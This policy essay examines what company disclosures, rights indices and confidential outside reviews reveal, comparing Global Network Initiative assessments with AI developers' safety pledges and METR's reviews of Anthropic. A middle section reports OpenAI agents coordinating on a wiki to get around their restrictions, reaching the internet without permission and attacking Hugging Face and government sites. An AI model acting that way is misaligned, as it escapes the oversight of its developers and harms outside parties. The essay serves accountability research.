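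Even where companies improved, something other than the pledge may explain it. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to assess the risks their services pose. Google does so through risk processes that, in Anjum's account, GNI's principles had influenced over time. The voluntary commitment may have made the law easier to obey, as Anjum says, but the law also gives Google a reason to keep those processes even if it leaves GNI. Zoom, MTN and Wikimedia already had some of the structures they used to carry out the principles, so GNI may partly attract companies that were careful to begin with.

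Scores from the 2020 edition of Ranking Digital Rights' index of companies allow a rough comparison between members and non-members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). The index's *P10a. Process for responding to government demands for user information* gave Google, Facebook and Microsoft full marks for explaining how they handle such demands. Apple, Twitter and AT&T also got full marks, although none of them is among the eleven members assessed in GNI's *2018/2019 Company Assessments*. Orange, which is among the eleven, scored 29 out of 100.

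These scores measure only what companies disclose about their process. At face value, they suggest that membership made little difference, but non-members may have copied practices that GNI's members developed. In that case, the pledge would have had a large effect that comparing members with non-members could not detect.

*The GNI Principles at Work* asks what the world would look like if GNI had never existed, and answers by pointing to its members' steady progress. This compares members with their own past, during years when laws, public expectations and the companies themselves were also changing. None of the evidence here separates the effect of a pledge from these other causes. To do that, a researcher would need something like the orders one government sent to similar companies inside and outside GNI, and each company's responses before and after the members joined.

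The digital-rights record suggests that the six signatories of the September 2026 AI accord will probably have larger safety teams and more detailed rules within a few years. GNI's assessors kept asking companies for clearer responsibilities and better procedures, and companies often supplied them. The auditors and board committees promised in the accord are likely to ask for much the same.

We can be less confident that these teams will stop dangerous launches. A human rights lawyer at Verizon who delays a foreign police request costs the company little revenue, while a safety researcher who delays a new model may cost it a lot and has to persuade colleagues who want to sell the model. The most useful new evidence would be an internal record showing that safety staff used the company's framework to delay a launch executives wanted.

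## What companies disclose and what they do

Most of what outsiders know about a company's safety team or human rights procedures comes from documents the company chose to publish. Researchers and campaign groups turn these documents into scores, which journalists often quote as if they measured conduct. The scores do reflect conduct to some extent, because a company that has tested a model thoroughly will usually have something specific to publish about the tests, and a company that has tested nothing would have to lie to match it.

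What a company discloses can still differ from what it does, because the company decides what to count and outsiders can mostly score only what it writes. Suppose a scorer gives a point to any developer that says it limits access to its models' weights to staff who need them. A developer that publishes that sentence earns the point even if it enforces the limit badly, while a developer with excellent security that publishes nothing gets zero. Once companies know which sentences earn points, they can raise their scores by disclosing more without changing what they do.

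### Scores for digital rights

Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecoms companies since 2015. Its researchers check what each company publishes against a list of questions, such as whether the company explains how it handles government demands for user data. The index covers more than 300 aspects of company policies that affect people's rights, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech* (2025). According to the organization's *Executive Summary; 2025 Big Tech Edition* (2025), it covers 14 companies and 43 services, from WhatsApp and WeChat to the voice assistants Alexa and Siri.

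Microsoft came first in 2025 with 50%, followed by Google's parent company Alphabet with 49% and Meta with 47%, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, a summary of the index. Microsoft's score means that its published policies earned half the available points, not that it respects its users' rights half the time. Ranking Digital Rights (2022) described its data as being about companies' public commitments. None of the 14 platforms passed in 2022.

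All three leaders belong to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), though companies that already published a lot may have been readier to join. Their scores are also based only on documents. GNI's assessors review real cases and see more of what happens inside a company, but most of what they find stays secret. Outsiders therefore have to choose between relying on the public scores and trusting a review they mostly can't see.

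The trend is discouraging even in what companies publish. Ranking Digital Rights concluded in 2025 that the companies were stagnating on their main human rights commitments and in some cases retreating from transparency. Global Voices noted an exception, which is that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had modestly improved what they disclose about their governance. This is probably among the easiest improvements to make. A Chinese company can announce that its board oversees privacy without gaining any power to refuse a police order, so a journalist in Shi Tao's position would be little safer.

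An index of documents can still help campaigners. One study of the 2018 edition drew on the index's internal papers and on interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise the study as finding that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information that strengthened their movements. For example, a campaigner who knows that a company has no published policy on government shutdown orders can ask for one and later quote it back to the company.

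### What a count of government requests leaves out

Many internet and telecoms companies also publish transparency reports on the requests they receive from governments. A typical report gives the number of requests for user data from each country over six months, and the share for which the company handed over at least some data. These figures record actual events, so they ought to be better evidence of conduct than a policy is, but they depend heavily on what the company counts as a request.

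Suppose the police in one country send an operator 1,000 requests, each for one person's records, and the operator refuses 300. In a second country, the police send a single order for the records of every phone that was near a protest, and the operator complies. The operator's report shows 1,000 requests and 70% compliance in the first country, and one request and 100% compliance in the second. A reader might well conclude that the first country has the surveillance problem. The company could correct that impression by also publishing the number of people affected.

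The compliance rate also usually counts partial disclosure the same as full disclosure. If a company's lawyers persuade the police to accept one week of records instead of five years, the report lists the request as one that produced data, just as it would if the company had handed over everything. GNI wants its members to narrow demands in this way, but a member that became much better at it might show no change in its published rate.

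When the police have direct access to a network, they make no demands for the company to count. A parent company also can't count a demand that its local subsidiary must keep secret from it. A low number can therefore mean that the police are restrained or that they no longer need to ask, even if the company reported every figure honestly.

AI developers face the same choice of what to count. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but an exercise could be a month of testing for biological weapons risks or an afternoon spent trying to make a chatbot swear. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no point for these exercises because they found no evidence of what the exercises covered.

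### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

The study by Wang and colleagues is the fullest attempt to check the AI pledges of 2023 against what companies disclosed. It covers 16 companies that signed the White House commitments: the seven original signatories, eight that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The eight commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text, and wrote a criterion for each. Scoring every company on every indicator required 480 decisions.

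The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They searched by hand and then with an AI search tool. Two of them independently scored every case, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but random scoring would produce agreement about half the time, so many of the scores were close calls.

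OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was a little over half. Wang and colleagues give it as 52% in the abstract on the journal's website, 54% in the abstract of the published paper and 53.3% in the results.

The averages for each commitment varied much more. The table's third column is an inference from what each commitment asks for and does not come from the study.

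| Commitment | Average score | Could a company keep it without telling the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Hardly, since people need a way to detect the marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | No |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | In part |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Yes, since much of the sharing is private |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Yes |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Yes, but it would miss good publicity |
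| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Hardly, since outsiders have to know about them |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Yes |

A low score is better evidence of a broken promise when the promised measure only works if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws. Wang and colleagues find this surprising, because a company that pays outsiders to find problems has good reason to publicize it. Most of those companies probably had no such scheme for their AI systems. Cohere did have an invitation-only scheme, but it published too little about it to earn a point.

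When a company has pledged to report publicly, failing to publish breaks the pledge. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as marketing, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations covering severe risks such as chemical or biological weapons. The missing evaluations are perhaps the study's strongest evidence that companies did less than they had promised.

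The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and they let companies withhold results about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The study scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that arguably never fell within the commitments. A company could therefore score zero without breaking its commitments.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work at the most advanced developers. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. About a fifth of this gap comes from the scoring itself, because the study gave each member two of the 30 total points, under information sharing, for belonging to the forum. The rest may reflect real effort, larger staffs or more practice at writing such documents. GNI's members were also at the top of the digital-rights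 index, and the cause is uncertain there too.

### How one indicator becomes a zero

The insider-threat indicator shows how much a score can leave unknown. Signatories promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. The criterion was whether a company implements such a programme for its models or AI services.

Anthropic received the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme as part of its security standard. This is reasonable evidence that the programme exists but weak evidence that it is robust, since the score does not depend on whether anyone tested the programme or how many staff it has.

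The researchers gave OpenAI a zero and recorded that they found no evidence, but the source they list beside the score is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The zero is correct under the study's rules, because the researchers did not accept journalism as evidence and because a job opening is not a working programme. However, a reader who concluded that OpenAI was doing nothing about insider threats would probably be wrong.

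IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce also scored zero, although all three sell services related to insider threats or similar security problems. The researchers found no clear statement that the companies used such services to protect their own AI. It would be odd for IBM not to use the protection it sells, though the company might not have extended it to a new AI team. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. The researchers found nothing relevant for six companies, including Apple and Adobe.

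The same score of zero therefore went to a company that was hiring, companies that sold the service, one that had announced a plan and several that were silent. Some of them may have done nothing. According to the study, a zero means only that its search did not find enough public documentation, and companies may have kept promises without publishing any evidence. Still, the headline finding that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights is easy to misread as meaning that 11 companies left their weights unprotected.

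Companies have a good reason to keep some security details secret, because those details could help a thief. That reason hardly applies to disclosing that a safeguard exists. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider programme without giving details that would help someone evade it. For each indicator on weight security, Wang and colleagues found at least one company that satisfied it, though none satisfied them all. This suggests that most companies could have disclosed more at little risk.

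### Points that show little

A positive score can be just as misleading. As far as the researchers know, Palantir, a data-analysis company, does not build frontier models, so it has no frontier model weights to protect. The study's detailed tables nevertheless give it full marks for protecting them, which makes it the top scorer on this commitment and raises the average to 22.9%. The average of 17% in the abstract counts Palantir's score as zero. Leaving the company out of the calculation makes more sense than giving it either score.

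The study's highest average, for marking audio and images as AI-made, has a similar explanation. Half of the 16 companies received full marks because they had no flagship model that generates either. Four of Inflection's 11 points came from this commitment. Without those four questions, its score falls from 37% to 27%.

Small differences in publicity also affected scores. Cohere received a point for external red-teaming because it took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 event where members of the public attacked several companies' models. Salesforce had run two external exercises but received no point, because the researchers could not tell from public information how organised they were. Salesforce may well have learned more about its models than Cohere did.

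Companies sometimes earned a point for a promise while also acting against it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse material, though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms also prevents the detection of such material. They had decided to reward constructive steps, and could not weigh a company's whole record against a promise as vague as "protecting children".

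Companies could easily exploit this kind of scoring, though no one has shown that an AI company has raised its score while its conduct stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that companies "control their scores" by deciding what to publish, and regard this as fairer than relying on leaks. Companies are already producing documents with their commitments in mind. The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies comply, and Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. The researchers praise that page, and it does make Anthropic easier to check. But a company could make a similar page about safety work that it would have done anyway, or that it does badly.

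The study recommends commitments that specify what evidence would count as success, fit each company's role, and require companies to report publicly on what they did, perhaps six months after signing. The first two changes would have prevented Palantir's strange result. The third would make a score of zero much more informative, because a company that had agreed to answer a question and then left it blank would have no innocent explanation. The White House accord of September 2026 reflects little of this advice, since its auditors report only to company boards.

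Without such a duty, AI developers will probably keep publishing more about capabilities, committees and procedures, with slower progress on severe risks and security. This prediction is based on the digital-rights record, where the leader of the 2025 index earned only half the available points after ten years of public scoring, and some of the clearest recent gains were in descriptions of governance. A better prediction would need repeated scores, because the study by Wang and colleagues covers one moment, and both the companies and their models have changed a great deal since the end of 2024.

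### What OpenAI knew about its own agents

A duty to report would help only with what a company knows. OpenAI, the top scorer in the study, spent much of 2026 finding out what its AI agents had done on the internet during training and testing. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. At the time, OpenAI's staff knew more about some of these episodes than others, so a disclosure rule could have achieved more in some cases.

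In one case, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). AI agents had used the wiki as a message board, and some posts discussed how to get around the agents' restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

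OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. It called the wiki episode misalignment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, and put it in a different category from its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A report that covered only security incidents could therefore have left out the wiki episode and still been accurate by OpenAI's definitions. A good disclosure rule would close this gap by defining the categories instead of leaving that to companies.

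The Hugging Face attack is a harder case, because staff saw warning signs without understanding them. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call traced it to agents moving through the network and decided the test could continue. A letter to OpenAI from the office of US Representative Casar (2026) mentions another warning on 5 July, after which testing again continued.

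The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data had been affected, and only afterwards learned that its own agents were responsible. A rule that required companies to report an incident within, say, three days of discovering it would not have required OpenAI to report anything while the attack was at its worst.

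A broader rule could have required OpenAI to report the June alert as suspicious activity. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But large companies receive many alerts, and if they had to disclose all of them, the important ones would be hard to find. The staff who misjudged the June alert might also have described it as minor in the report.

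On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, along with data from the Census Bureau. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the company discovered this during a continuing review of its models' unexpected behaviour, so it seems to have learned of the access only afterwards. It found no sign that the agents had used the regulator's credentials, seen private information or changed anything.

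The review was incomplete. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and several state governments, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. It had found some of the evidence on the open web and passed it to the company. Two weeks earlier, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) had reported that the agents had communicated through more than ten other websites that OpenAI had not disclosed.

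OpenAI says the harm on the government sites was slight. The delay matters more, because no disclosure rule could have made OpenAI report visits it had not yet discovered. Similarly, the White House demanded in October that AI companies report security incidents, but in practice they can report only the incidents they detect. Telecoms operators have the same problem with direct access.

A government could require developers to monitor their agents and keep records of what the agents do, which would at least reduce unnoticed incidents. Without that requirement, a duty to disclose may reward companies that do not look for incidents. In its letter, Casar's office asked OpenAI about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and complained that the company had neither confirmed nor denied them. OpenAI says it now watches its agents' reasoning and tool use more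 closely. If so, it may well report more incidents next year even if its agents behave better, while a competitor that hardly monitors its agents could truthfully report none.

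## Confidential assessments by outside reviewers

A developer that hardly monitors its agents will have few incidents to report, but an outside reviewer with access to its staff and records could notice the lack of monitoring. Companies rarely give such access to people who are free to publish whatever they find. Usually, the reviewer sees confidential material and the public gets only a verdict or a summary. How much the public can trust the verdict depends on who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw and who could remove material from the report.

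The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has used confidential outside reviews to assess its members for more than a decade, and its first public report covers 2013 and 2014. AI developers started using such reviews later, and the terms of their reviews are still changing.

### How GNI assesses a company

A phone operator that joins the Global Network Initiative (GNI), for example, reports on itself to GNI's board after a year. Outside assessments come later, under the procedure in the initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024).

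The accountability committee of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) accredits a pool of assessors, and the operator picks one, negotiates the fee and pays it. Their contract also sets the timetable, the countries covered and any extra secrecy the operator wants. An assessor who hopes for repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient. To limit this, GNI says assessors may charge only their usual fees, must follow a gifts policy and, for 12 months afterwards, may not take a job with the operator or do other GNI-related work for it. But assessments are at least two years apart, so the same firm can still do the next one.

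The assessment starts with a review of the operator's procedures, using a list of questions with suggested word limits. The suggested limit is 100 words for when staff must escalate a problem, and 500 for how the operator responds to government demands, including whether it insists on written orders and interprets them narrowly. The operator may draft most of the answers, which the assessor then checks by asking further questions and requesting evidence. The assessor must write some sections alone, including the one on weaknesses and recommendations, and remains responsible for the whole report.

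Letting companies write the first draft saves money. An assessor has a fair chance of catching a false statement in the draft, but will find it harder to notice what the company left out.

### Eight cases out of thousands

Each assessment covers about eight cases. GNI suggests that four should concern government demands, split between privacy and free expression, and that at least two should show how the company investigates risks in advance. It wants the sample to include refusals and court challenges as well as compliance. In the 2021–22 round, assessors reviewed 88 cases and held 114 interviews, about ten for each of the eleven companies listed in GNI's *2021/2022 Company Assessments*.

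GNI's campaign groups, academics and investors have some influence over which cases the assessor sees. Suppose newspapers have reported that the operator shut down its network in one province during an election. A campaign group can add the shutdown to a list of suggested cases. The operator and the assessor make the final choice, but if they leave the shutdown out, the assessor's report has to mention the suggestion and explain why they didn't include it. This makes it much harder for a company to avoid a case that outsiders already know about than one they haven't heard of.

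With so few cases, an assessor could easily miss a recurring failure. If a company mishandled 5% of the demands it received, a random sample of eight would include no mishandled demands about two times in three. GNI's cases also aren't chosen at random, since the company helps to choose them.

### From the draft to the verdict

The company gets two chances to correct the draft report and remove confidential material before GNI's accountability committee sees it. The assessor may include non-public information only with the company's permission.

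A task force drawn from the committee then has three weeks to read the report online, without downloading or printing it. The task force questions the company and the assessor for at least an hour. Even in that session, the assessor may not reveal confidential information that the company kept out of the report.

GNI's sample voting form divides twelve votes among six companies, three campaign groups, two academics and one investor. The company under review can't vote. A favourable finding needs eight votes, including at least half of each group, so the investor could block it alone, as could two of the three campaign groups. This is a better safeguard than you might expect when companies hold half the votes. However, an unfavourable finding appears to need the same majority, in which case four of the six companies could block it. It is unclear what happens if neither finding gets enough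 votes.

GNI's board makes the final decision. If it puts a company under special review, the company has 120 days to fix its problems, and the board can extend that period for as long as it thinks necessary.

No company is publicly known to have failed. In both the 2018–19 and 2021–22 rounds, the board found that all eleven companies were making good-faith efforts. If each assessment had an independent one-in-ten chance of failure, 22 passes in a row would happen only about 10% of the time. The true chance of failure is therefore probably lower than one in ten, although the assessments weren't fully independent because most of the same companies took part in both rounds.

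This could mean that GNI's members behave well, that good faith is an easy standard to meet, or that companies fix their worst problems before the vote. The public can't tell which, because it sees only a verdict on each company, a summary of common lessons, and each company's own account of the outcome, in whatever format the company chooses. GNI tells companies to avoid the words "compliance" and "pass" in that account. Avoiding them is accurate, given how soft the standard is, but a customer who wants to know whether a company passed won't get a plain answer.

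### Secret orders and unpublished studies

Assessors may never learn of some of the most intrusive government demands. In the United States, the government can serve a company with a surveillance order and forbid it to reveal that the order exists. GNI accepts that the law may prevent companies from disclosing information, and that they may withhold other material to protect legal privilege, users' privacy, contracts or their competitive position.

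GNI partially remedies this by requiring assessors to state whether they had enough access and describe any withholding that affected their work. This works if the company can tell assessors that it has orders from a particular agency that it isn't allowed to show them. But if the company can't admit that it has received any orders, assessors can't report the gap because they don't know about it.

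GNI makes this worse by discouraging companies and assessors from choosing cases they can't describe in enough detail for a useful discussion. That is sensible for a one-hour meeting, but it steers the assessment away from secret orders. A favourable verdict therefore mostly covers demands the company is allowed to discuss.

Human rights impact assessments, the studies companies commission on how a product or a new market might harm people's rights, can also stay private. GNI's assessors ask when a company carries out such a study and how it tells the people it consulted what it did about the findings. The toolkit has no question about whether the company published the study. A company could commission a damning study, adopt three of its ten recommendations and publish a one-page summary, and the public probably would not learn about the other seven, though the assessor might.

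### A resignation and GNI's reply

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, one of GNI's academic members, objected to the evaluation system as a whole and resigned in February 2016. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, its directors, Labowitz and Posner (2016), called for "a credible and transparent system" for evaluating whether companies respected human rights standards. They also wrote that GNI lacked money, staff, suitable governance and a shared vision, and that it was premature to agree terms for admitting a group of telecoms companies. They left because they saw too little willingness among GNI's board and members to deal with these problems.

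This criticism deserves some weight because it came from a member. But the letter is mostly about GNI's capacity and direction, and it contains no accusation that any company broke its promises or that any assessor covered for one. GNI has since partly addressed the complaint about transparency by publishing its toolkit, so outsiders can at least learn how an assessment works.

GNI defends the secrecy by arguing that companies share more when the discussion is confidential, which lets its board examine sensitive cases in detail. This is plausible, because a campaign group on the task force can question Google for an hour about particular government demands, and few companies would agree to that in public. In exchange, the group can't share what it learns outside GNI. If it discovers that a company needlessly gave the police a dissident's messages, it can vote against the company and attach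 a signed statement for the board, but it can't tell the dissident's supporters.

The defence of confidentiality is strongest for details of how a company resisted a government order. A government would learn much less from knowing that the task force voted eight to three, or that a company refused to show an assessor a whole category of records. GNI's list of what it reports to the public includes the verdict but not the vote count.

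GNI changed its procedure for the fifth round, which began in 2024. The accountability committee now holds the review meetings, which the board used to hold. Companies are assessed in groups instead of all at once, which is why Anjum could report on six for 2025 while others were still waiting. Companies may also bring a live case to the committee as a practice exercise and get advice in time to use it. These changes should make assessments more timely and easier to run. The public will now see verdicts every year but will learn little more about any single company.

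### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews of an AI developer are METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and its *Updates* lists five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026 of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Unlike a GNI assessor, METR publishes its reviews under its own name, including its disagreements with the company.

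The first concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued in a report that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It shared the unredacted report, a critique by its own staff, and samples of test data with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and let METR interview key employees. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on. Anthropic answered it, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

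An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic revised its report to address many of them, and the final review raised 9 minor and 3 significant issues. METR agreed that the risk was low and that the redactions were reasonable. METR disclosed both counts; with only the final one, readers might think Anthropic's report had been nearly right from the start. If GNI's members make similar corrections between the first draft and the vote, outsiders can't see how many.

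METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. For example, METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

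Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR wrote an updated review in addition to its original one. METR published both versions and recommended the original, which described the report as METR first received it. A company therefore couldn't erase the criticism by fixing the text afterwards. GNI could adopt the same practice without revealing any government's orders.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted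 otherwise. Lucas Sato of METR gave a similar assurance about METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and listed what was missing, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning.

### The evidence behind "about twice as fast"

The most ambitious review so far was also the most heavily redacted. In it, METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less and less time to test each new model.

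The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

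Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the assessment that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a respectable reason. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside researchers might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

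METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would let someone other than Anthropic decide who sees the evidence, though Congress has trouble keeping information confidential.

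The review also showed how a public statement can be accurate and still leave the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company called a higher true figure plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR couldn't have made this point without access to the private report, and an assessor under GNI's rules couldn't have published it without the company's permission.

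### When Anthropic must accept a review

These reviews happened largely because Anthropic wanted them. Since version 3.0 of February 2026, its safety framework has included a narrow duty to seek outside review. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a full review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and has left so much out of the public version of its risk report that a reader couldn't properly judge that conclusion.

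One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in pace, with AI itself plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Suppose Anthropic's staff estimate that progress is 1.8 times as fast as before, and an outside researcher with the same data estimates 2.1. Anthropic can conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold, so the review stays optional even though a second opinion would be most useful in such a case.

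Such a disagreement could realistically happen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

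Two other provisions make the duty less dependent on the chief executive's judgement. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if the public version omits too much. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, has also been able to demand a review, and the company's choice of reviewer requires its approval.

In a compulsory review, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and publishes its own findings, including its opinion of the redactions. It must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to criticise. The policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone there. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether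 a launch goes ahead, so a reviewer who thinks the model is too dangerous can tell the public but can't block the launch.

Anthropic also promises to commission a yearly outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is the closest equivalent to a GNI assessment, because both examine procedures rather than outcomes. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

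Optional reviews can have weaker terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October 2026 review of another part of the August report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers have to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

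### Can METR be independent?

Anthropic announced better terms that same month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto and may redact only information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

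Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

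Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings. The worry about money seems weaker, since METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR can't easily replace its access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Gyges also suggests that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is harder to reconcile with the fact that Anthropic gave METR more access after METR publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate.

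The company under review chooses METR, just as it chooses its GNI assessor. METR has two advantages: Anthropic didn't pay it for the November assessment, and it can publish its own opinion. GNI's advantage is that a separate board makes the decision. A company can leave GNI to avoid an unfavourable verdict, but people would notice.

Government testers are independent in a different way, because no developer appoints their staff. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both began as "AI safety institutes", test models by agreement with developers. In November 2024 they published the results of joint tests they had run on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Such institutes can draw on government weapons expertise that a nonprofit would struggle to obtain. But those agreements gave them no power to block a launch, and testing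 a model reveals less about a company's internal conduct than spending eleven weeks in its offices.

The table compares these arrangements. The METR column describes the terms announced in October 2026.

| | GNI | Compulsory review under Anthropic's policy | METR's team at Anthropic | US and UK government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The company, from GNI's accredited pool | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic | The developer agrees to testing by the institute |
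| What does the reviewer see? | Procedures, staff and about eight cases, minus what the company withholds | The full risk report, minus what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Models, sometimes before release |
| Who can redact? | The company, before GNI's committee reads the report and again before publication | Anthropic cuts its own public report, and the reviewer must protect confidential information | Anthropic, in categories set in advance | Depends on the agreement |
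| Who decides? | GNI's board decides whether the company meets the standard | Anthropic decides whether to launch | Anthropic decides whether to launch | The developer decides whether to launch |
| What does the public get? | A verdict and a summary | The reviewer's own report | METR's own report | Whatever the institute publishes |

### More favourable verdicts

GNI's record suggests that outside reviews of AI developers will produce many favourable verdicts that the public can't check. Most of the causes of GNI's results are also present in AI. Companies choose their reviewers, see drafts before publication and can fix problems in time. Careful companies are also more likely to volunteer, which may be why Anthropic has had so many reviews.

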